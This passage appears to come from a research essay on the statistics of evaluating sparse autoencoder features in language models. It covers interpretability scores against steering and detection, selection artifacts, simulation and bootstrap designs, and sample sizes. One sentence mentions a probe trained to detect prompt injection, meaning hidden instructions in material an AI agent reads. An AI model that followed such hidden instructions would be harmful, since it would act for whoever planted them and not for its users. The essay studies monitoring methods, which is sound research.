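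A description that is far too broad can still score highly on the interpretability test. Text about Dart fits "web development", so a judge would correctly pick the activating windows. The judge would also be right about the random windows, which seldom contain web development of any kind. The error would show only on other kinds of web development text, which the test is unlikely to include.

The AxBench results also show why evidence from steering is a poor guide to a feature's usefulness for monitoring. The features that Wu and colleagues chose for detection were much better detectors than the features with matching descriptions, but slightly worse for steering.

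SAEBench measures detection by taking the feature whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, then training a simple classifier on it. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs clearly beat a baseline of 0.65 for classifiers trained on the model's raw activations, but that scores differed little between SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated the test five times on one SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Average accuracy was 0.722 with one feature and 0.852 with five, so a single feature often captures only part of a concept. Two SAEs' single-feature scores must differ by about 0.035 to confidently rule out noise. A newer version of the test, with 113 datasets instead of five, lowers this threshold to 0.004.

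Features can also work well in a specialized field such as clinical trials. *SAE-Audit* (2026) found that SAE features detected 58 attributes from expert annotations with an F1 above 0.5, compared with 19 for random directions and 5 for individual neurons. In the same study, a language model named the features that a probe had selected for predicting whether a trial would be completed. A second model then used each name to identify the passages where the feature was active.

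| Type of feature | Passed standard test | Passed harder test |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 46% | 25% |
| Neurons | 25% | 7% |
| Random directions | 20% | 4% |

The harder test cut the pass rate for SAE features nearly in half, but it raised their advantage over random directions from about twofold to about sixfold. A test with easy examples therefore makes names look more accurate than they are and hides some of the difference between good features and meaningless ones.

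### SAE features against ordinary probes

Anyone with enough labelled texts to choose a good feature could also train an ordinary probe, which usually works at least as well. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes built on SAE features with ordinary probes under difficult conditions, such as scarce data, wrong labels and test texts unlike the training texts. The SAE probes did worse on average, and adding them to a set of ordinary methods didn't consistently help.

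*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, tested a more realistic monitoring task, detecting harmful intent in kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. Linear probes again did better, and partly because of this result the DeepMind team gave SAE research lower priority.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) finds that ordinary probes recover known concepts far better than SAEs do, but that the probes' performance drops sharply when two concepts almost always occur together in the training texts (a correlation of about 0.9 or more). In *SAE-Audit*, predictions from SAE features were at least as accurate as predictions from the model's raw activity.

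The main reason to build a monitor from SAE features is therefore that people can understand them. If a feature has an accurate description, a reviewer can use it to see why an alarm went off and decide whether the alarm is real. The interpretability score is relevant to reviewing alarms in this way, even if it predicts recall poorly.

### What selecting good detectors would do to the correlation

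No published study seems to report the correlation between interpretability scores and detection accuracy both before and after feature selection. Tian and colleagues report it only for the features that passed their filters. Wang and colleagues found a fall in tau for steering, but that result can't substitute for the missing comparison, because Guo and colleagues proved that activations on ordinary text do not generally determine the effect of changing them.

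The closest parallel comes from Chanin's comparison of how different SAEBench measures ranked the same SAEs. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 among four SAEs with large differences in design or sparsity, but only 0.08 among four close variants of a single design. A narrower range of quality and a larger share of noise would produce a drop like this, even if the measures were equally valid for similar and dissimilar SAEs.

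Selecting features is routine in monitoring. Mallagundla and Patel, for example, kept 150 features per layer, or about 1%. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained a probe to spot prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads) and used the 128 features with the largest weights to build a steering direction.

Selecting features by detection accuracy is close to selecting them by interpretability score. The table applies the formula for direct range restriction to three possible starting correlations between interpretability and detection.

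| All features | Top 10% by detection | Top 1% by detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

If the true correlation were 0.24, the expected correlation in a sample of the best 150 features in a layer would be about 0.08, and roughly one in six such samples would have a negative correlation by chance.

Measuring the selected features on new texts doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose interpretability correlates at 0.5 with performance on the new texts, and the detection test used for selection correlates at 0.6 with interpretability and 0.8 with that performance. Among the top 10% of features by the detection test, the correlation between interpretability and performance would fall from 0.5 to 0.18. A selector unrelated to interpretability would not lower it. The drop should therefore be larger in monitoring studies than in steering studies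 whose selector has little to do with how describable a feature is.

The limited scale of the interpretability score would reduce the correlation further. In Tian and colleagues' sample, 65% of the features scored at least 0.9, which means 13 or 14 correct answers on a 14-window test. Most of the best detectors would probably have one of these two scores.

Still, some reversals at the top of a ranking are real. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) ranked features by how much removing them harmed the model's predictions, and checked whether the same features reappeared in an SAE retrained from a different random start. Across all features, importance and reproducibility were weakly positively correlated in every model, between 0.11 and 0.19. Yet in five of the ten models, only 5% to 11% of the 50 most important features reappeared, compared with 47% to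 63% of all features.

Range restriction can't explain such a low average in the selected group. The cause was a single direction that dominated the model's activity, which each SAE had reconstructed from a different set of features. When Delisle and Tan removed that direction before training, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 reappeared in the affected models. A lower average interpretability score among the best detectors than among other features would also be evidence that interpretability and usefulness really diverge, but a weak correlation among the best detectors would not.

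## How to design an evaluation that separates the explanations

Wang and colleagues reported correlations only between averages for whole SAEs. To tell a selection artifact from a real divergence, a team needs all three scores for individual features, including features that the selector would reject. It also needs to know how much selection and noise alone would lower the correlation.

### Sampling and scoring

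A team should first define the population, such as all features in an SAE that activate at least once in a million tokens. Before looking at any results, it should also choose whether the unit of analysis is the feature or the whole SAE, because the correlation between interpretability scores and usefulness can be positive for one and negative for the other.

Next, the team draws a random sample of features and measures each one's interpretability score, selector score and steering performance before dropping any. If that is impractical, it can steer a large share of the high-ranked features and a small share of the low-ranked ones, as long as it draws both at random and records the sampling probabilities. The interpretability scores must come from the same features it steers.

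The team then chooses steering strengths and sets of features using one part of the data and reports results on another. Jørgensen and Hansen did this for steering strength, with 20 instructions and 20 candidate strengths per feature. They chose a strength using 15 of the instructions, scored it on the other five, and repeated this until each group of five had been held out once. They ran the whole process ten times with new splits and averaged the results. The average depends less on how the instructions happen to be divided than the result of a single split would.

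The evaluation needs to score some features twice, with new example texts and new instructions the second time. The correlation between the two sets of scores estimates their reliability. Repeating only the measurement of a whole SAE's average score is not enough, as Chanin's repeated runs of the SAEBench interpretability test show. For one SAE, the average over 1,000 features had a standard deviation of 0.004 when each of five runs used new features and 0.002 when all five used the same ones. Taken at face value, this implies a reliability of 1 − (0.002/0.004)² = 0.75 for a single feature's score. For a smaller SAE, both figures were 0.003, implying a reliability of zero. Scoring 200 features twice would be far more informative. If the true reliability were 0.4, it would give an estimate to within about 0.12.

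Finally, the team compares features within the same SAE, or at least within the same model, layer and sparsity level. Subtracting each SAE's average from its features' scores removes differences between SAEs.

The plan should also state the rules for excluding data. *Look Before You Steer* excludes degenerate text, such as outputs shorter than five tokens or outputs in which one token appears more than 15 times in a row, which removed about 24% of the outputs at one layer. It also bases its main conclusions only on settings in which at least half of the features reached the refusal threshold, but it excludes one setting with 54% as borderline. Exceptions like this weaken the rule's protection against choosing convenient data.

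### Controls with a known answer

A team can check its procedure on SAEs for which it already knows the answer. Chanin took a Google SAE for Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its output directions, so every feature kept its encoder row but received another feature's output direction. The interpretability score stayed at 0.790, but the score on a SAEBench test fell from 0.697 to 0.290. That test uses features to edit one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, without changing others.

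Running the steering test on a shuffled SAE would measure how much the feature description contributes to the correlation between interpretability and steering scores. In a shuffled SAE, what a feature detects is unrelated to how it changes the text, so any remaining correlation probably comes from the description, which both tests use. No published study seems to have run this test.

Random features are another control. Chanin's SAE with random weights and the same sparsity had an interpretability score of 0.694, close to the 0.71 a judge can get by always answering "none". But the choice of baseline seems to matter. Chanin reports that Korznikov et al. (2026) found that random-feature baselines matched trained SAEs on interpretability, probing and causal editing. Heap et al. (2026) recommend routinely including randomized baselines in such evaluations in *Automated Interpretability Metrics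 Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

### Simulating what selection alone would leave

The central test compares the correlation among the selected features with the correlation that selection and noise would leave if a single relation held for all features. A permutation test can't do this. *Look Before You Steer* shuffled its data 1,000 times to test whether correlations differed from zero, but here zero is the wrong benchmark, because selection alone can leave a correlation of 0.20 or −0.03. The team has to simulate the right benchmark from the full random sample:

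1. Estimate the correlations among interpretability, selector and steering, and correct them for noise with the repeated scores.
2. Draw artificial features from a three-dimensional normal distribution with these correlations. Then stretch each score to a realistic shape, so that most features barely steer and many descriptions are nearly perfect.
3. Add noise by imitating the real tests, for example 14 windows of text and five instructions per feature.
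4. Check that the artificial features have about the same averages, spreads and correlations as the real ones before selection, and adjust the model if they don't.
5. Apply the real selection rule, including any choice of the best among several sets, and calculate the correlation among the features that remain.

Averaging over a few thousand runs gives the selection-only prediction. The artificial features are essential because if the team resampled real features and selected again, the prediction would include any real divergence in the data, and the two correlations would match.

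The next step is to find the difference

D = observed correlation among selected features − predicted correlation

and its uncertainty. In a paired bootstrap, the team draws a new sample of the same size from its real features, with replacement, and recalculates both correlations from it. The middle 95% of the differences from many such samples is the interval for D. Both correlations come from the same features each time, so the errors they share partly cancel. If the data come from many SAEs, the team should resample whole SAEs, because features in one SAE are not independent.

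Suppose a team scores 2,000 random features and keeps the 200 with the highest selector values. Interpretability and steering correlate at 0.45 across the full sample, and the selector correlates at 0.5 with interpretability and 0.6 with steering. Selection alone should leave a correlation of 0.27 among the features kept. If the team observes 0.05, then D, the observed correlation minus the expected one, is −0.22, with an interval of roughly −0.37 to −0.07. This is good evidence that the relation is weaker among the selected features than selection alone would make it. If the team had started with 200 features and kept 20, the interval would run from about −0.7 to 0.3, and the same result would be very weak evidence.

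A D of zero does not show that describable features steer well. If interpretability and steering are nearly uncorrelated in the full sample, the prediction will also be close to zero, and D can then be zero. The team therefore has to report the full-sample correlation alongside D. D can also be positive. Wang and colleagues noticed that in Qwen-2.5-3B, features with extremely high steering scores also tended to have higher interpretability scores.

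### What each explanation predicts

Several other measurements help identify the cause of a low correlation. In the table, "steering on interpretability" means the slope of a regression that predicts steering from interpretability. The correction for noise uses reliabilities measured among the selected features.

| Cause | Slope that selection leaves unchanged | Spread among selected features | Correlation corrected for noise | Effect of a looser cutoff |
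|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection on steering itself | Interpretability on steering | Much narrower for steering, nearly the same for interpretability | Positive, but below the full-sample value | Rises gradually to the full-sample value |
| Selection on a collider | Steering on interpretability, with the selector also in the regression | Much narrower for the selector, somewhat narrower for both scores | Below the full-sample value, sometimes negative | Rises gradually, sometimes from negative to positive |
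| Noisier steering scores | Steering on interpretability | The same or wider for steering | Equal to the full-sample value | Changes only as reliability changes |
| Real divergence across all features | All slopes are near zero or negative from the start | No particular change | Near zero or negative before and after selection | Stays near zero or negative |
| Real divergence among effective features | None | No particular change | Below the simulated value | Stays low until weaker features enter, then rises |

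The rows for selection apply when the relation is linear and the cutoff keeps only the features that score highest on the selector. Keeping both the highest and lowest scorers widens the selector's spread and can raise the correlation.

Noise is the easiest cause to test directly, because the team can remeasure the selected features without changing the selection. If their steering scores have a reliability of 0.40, doubling the number of instructions should raise it to 0.57, and an observed correlation of 0.20 should rise to about 0.24. If range restriction also lowered the correlation, adding instructions would not recover that part of the loss.

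Loosening the cutoff is the best way to tell a real divergence among effective features from ordinary selection. A team can calculate the correlation for the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of features and plot it against the simulated values. If several causes act together, no row of the table will fit completely, but the simulation can include both selection and noise.

### Weighting and Heckman's model

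A team that tests mostly high-ranked features can still estimate the correlation across all features by inverse-probability weighting. A feature that had probability p of entering the steering test gets the weight w = 1/p, because it stands for that many features in the population. The weighted average of a score x is

Σ(w x) / Σw

Using weighted averages for the means, variances and covariance gives a weighted Pearson correlation.

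Take an SAE with 16,384 features and a budget for steering 600. The team computes the selector for every feature, then draws 300 at random from the top 1,638 and 300 from the other 14,746. The weights are 5.5 and 49. For estimates about the whole SAE, an approximate measure of the sample's information is

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

which is about 366 here. The team loses some precision for the whole population, but it has 300 features in the top tenth, whereas a simple random sample of 600 would contain about 60.

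Weighting fails when some features had no chance of being selected for testing. *Look Before You Steer* kept only the 300 features with the highest contrast scores, so no weights can extend its correlations to the rest of the SAE. Very small selection probabilities are nearly as bad. If the team had drawn only ten low-ranked features, each would have a weight of about 1,475, and the effective sample size would drop to 12. The weights are also wrong if someone replaced unpromising features with more promising ones after the draw.

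Heckman's selection model, named after the economist James Heckman, is for data in which nobody recorded the reasons for selection. Suppose a researcher steered only the features that seemed promising, but interpretability scores exist for all of them. The model has one equation for steering and another for whether the researcher tested the feature:

S = β₀ + β₁M + e

tested if a + bM + cW + u > 0

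Here W affects the chance that a feature is tested but has no effect on steering, and u includes the researcher's hunches. If those hunches help predict steering, u and e are positively correlated. The researcher tests a feature with a poor description only when the hunch is strong, so the tested features with poor descriptions steer unusually well, and the estimated slope β₁ is too flat.

Among the tested features, the average steering score is

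β₀ + β₁M + γ λ(a + bM + cW)

where λ(x) is the height of the standard normal curve at x divided by the area to its left, and γ depends on the correlation between u and e. The researcher first estimates a, b and c from all features, tested or not, and uses them to calculate λ for each tested feature. A regression of steering on interpretability and λ then gives a corrected slope. If γ is clearly different from zero, selection has biased the uncorrected result. The usual standard errors are wrong, however, because λ is itself an estimate.

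The method depends heavily on W. A random place in a queue would work as W if the computing budget ran out before the end of the queue. Without such a variable, λ depends only on M and is almost a straight line over an ordinary range (1.14, 0.80 and 0.51 at −0.5, 0 and 0.5). The regression then can't separate λ from M, and small errors produce large changes in the slope. The model also assumes that u and e are normally distributed, which is doubtful for steering scores because many are zero. Random sampling with recorded probabilities is safer for a new study.

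### How many features or SAEs

The number of independent cases needed to tell a correlation r from zero, with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level, is about

n = (2.80 / artanh r)² + 3

where artanh r is half the natural logarithm of (1 + r)/(1 − r).

| True correlation | Independent cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 37 |
| 0.30 | 85 |
| 0.20 | 194 |
| 0.10 | 783 |

A study with 90 cases can reliably detect correlations of about 0.29 or larger, equivalent to a tau of 0.19. Detecting the correlation of 0.13 that remained after selection would take about 470 SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues trained and evaluated more than 200 SAEs for SAEBench, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.20 if the SAEs were independent. SAEs that share a model or a design are not fully independent, so a study would need more of them than these calculations indicate.

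The existing study is small for comparing SAEs but fairly large for comparing features. Its 90 SAEs have 9,000 features with both scores, and keeping the top tenth of each SAE's features, as ranked by the selector, would leave 900. That is enough to detect a correlation of about 0.10 within SAEs, again ignoring any dependence between features.

These figures refer to the observed correlation, which noise lowers. If the true correlation is 0.20 and the two scores have reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, the observed correlation is only 0.09, and the number of features needed rises from 194 to about 980. Scoring every feature twice raises the reliabilities to 0.57 and 0.67 and lowers the number of features to about 510, but this takes 1,020 rounds of scoring instead of 980. Once a team has enough repeats to estimate reliability, scoring new features is therefore slightly better than rescoring old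 ones.

Comparing average interpretability, such as between effective features and the rest, requires a different threshold. Chanin gives a threshold of 3.93 standard deviations for the difference between two single runs, which is 0.016 for averages over 1,000 features. With 100 features, the noise should be about three times as large, so the threshold should be about 0.05.

### How much better the choices get

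An engineer uses an interpretability score to make choices, so an evaluation should also measure how good the choices are. Recovery is the share of the possible improvement that a score achieves:

recovery = (average of the picks − average of all) / (average of the best possible picks − average of all)

Random picking has an expected recovery of 0%, and perfect picking has 100%.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that an overall correlation can be a misleading guide to how well scores pick the best answer. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and its scores correlated at 0.47 with reference scores across all answers. But picking the highest-scored answer for each prompt gave a recovery of only 21%. GPT-5 found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks.

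The judge's scores agreed with the reference scores mostly because some prompts had better answers overall. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Among answers to the same prompt, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.27. The judge also gave only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs of answers tied.

If scores are normally distributed, recovery should equal the correlation within the candidate group, because picks based on a score with correlation ρ are on average ρ times as far above the group's mean as the best possible picks. Landesberg's comparison of five judges on 500 prompts fits this well.

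| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Landesberg also suggests, as a rough guide, that a within-prompt correlation of 0.17 is enough for 25% recovery. That seems optimistic, since the main judge had a correlation of 0.27 and reached only 21%.

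In the study of 90 SAEs, the SAEs correspond to prompts and the features to answers. The correlation between SAE averages is 0.45, so someone choosing an SAE for its average steering score would have a recovery of about 45%. After selection, the correlation is 0.13, so someone choosing an SAE for its best features would have a recovery of about 13%. Choosing the most interpretable 10% of features within an SAE gains almost nothing. Wang and colleagues don't report the average steering score for the best possible 10%, but if it is about 0.85 above the overall average, as in the earlier invented example, recovery is −5%, 2% and −3% in the three models.

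The mix of candidates also affects the results. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at ranking the similar answers. A random sample of features contains many that hardly steer at all, so a score that only detected those would also look useful. A team should therefore report recovery both for all features and for only those that have passed the selector.

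Ties are partly fixable. On 7,000 pairs of answers, having the judge compare the two answers instead of scoring each one separately cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. But direct comparison did worse than separate scoring in a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget. For features, the simplest way to reduce ties is a longer and harder interpretability test.

### A reanalysis of the 90 SAEs

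Wang and colleagues say they have released their scripts and experiment logs. If the logs contain scores for individual features, most of the reanalysis requires no new measurements.

The first task is to build a table of the 9,000 features, listing each feature's interpretability, Delta Token Confidence and steering score on each instruction, and to reproduce the published taus of 0.298 and 0.082. Checking the code should also settle two discrepancies in the paper. For BatchTopK SAEs in Gemma-2-9B, the steering score after selection is 0.353 in one chart and 0.424 in another. The main text says the selector amplifies one feature and leaves the others unchanged, while the appendix says the others stay at zero. If the code removed all other features from the model's activity, Delta Token Confidence would mostly measure the damage from removing them.

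The next step is to calculate the three correlations among interpretability, the selector and steering within each SAE, then average them across SAEs. With 9,000 features, the average should have a standard error of about 0.01, small enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.05 from zero. This analysis should include both the signed change in token confidence and its absolute size, because Wang and colleagues selected features from both tails.

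The reanalysis should then replace the choice among up to 14 sets with a fixed rule, such as taking the ten features in each SAE with the largest change in either direction. This removes the advantage of picking the best result and averages the same number of features for every SAE. The reanalysis can compute tau across the 90 SAEs using the interpretability of those ten features as well as each SAE's overall average. Running the original procedure on 1,000 random rankings would show how much of the rise in steering scores is due to luck.

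For the 900 selected features, the simulation above gives the correlation expected from selection and noise. A similar simulation for the SAE averages assumes that an SAE's true steering score follows interpretability as closely after selection as before, then adds the sampling noise of an average over ten features. For the paired bootstrap, the team resamples whole SAEs and recalculates both taus each time, which also provides the missing test of the fall from 0.298 to 0.082. A stricter version compares only SAEs with the same model and sparsity target, which leaves 180 of the 4,005 pairs, so its interval will be wide.

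Only reliability probably requires new measurements. The table gives estimates of the compute needed to measure it for all 90 SAEs on two A800 graphics processors, based on figures that Wang and colleagues report.

| New measurement | Computing time | Judge fees |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability again, with new windows | 15 hours | Not reported |
| Steering again at the strengths already chosen, with five new instructions | 230 hours | $65 |
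| Complete steering evaluation again | 1,620 hours | $450 |

The middle row is based on the assumption that resource use is proportional to the number of texts. The original evaluation needs at least 35 texts per feature, 30 to choose the strength and five to score the feature, but a repeat at the same strength needs only five.

Wang and colleagues have also built sets of up to 16,000 feature descriptions and plan to extend their evaluation to these sets. A team could use them to draw the stratified sample of 600 features from a single SAE. Steering those 600 features in Gemma-2-2B would take about 90 hours and cost about $30.

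The team should write down what each result would mean before it opens the logs. If the average correlation within SAEs is below about 0.05 after correction for noise, interpretability and steering diverge across all features, and there was almost no correlation for selection to remove. If it is 0.20 or more and the selected features match the simulation, the drop in correlation is a selection artifact. If it is 0.20 or more and the interval for D lies entirely below zero, the divergence is specific to effective features. If it is between 0.05 and 0.20, the team would need the larger sample.
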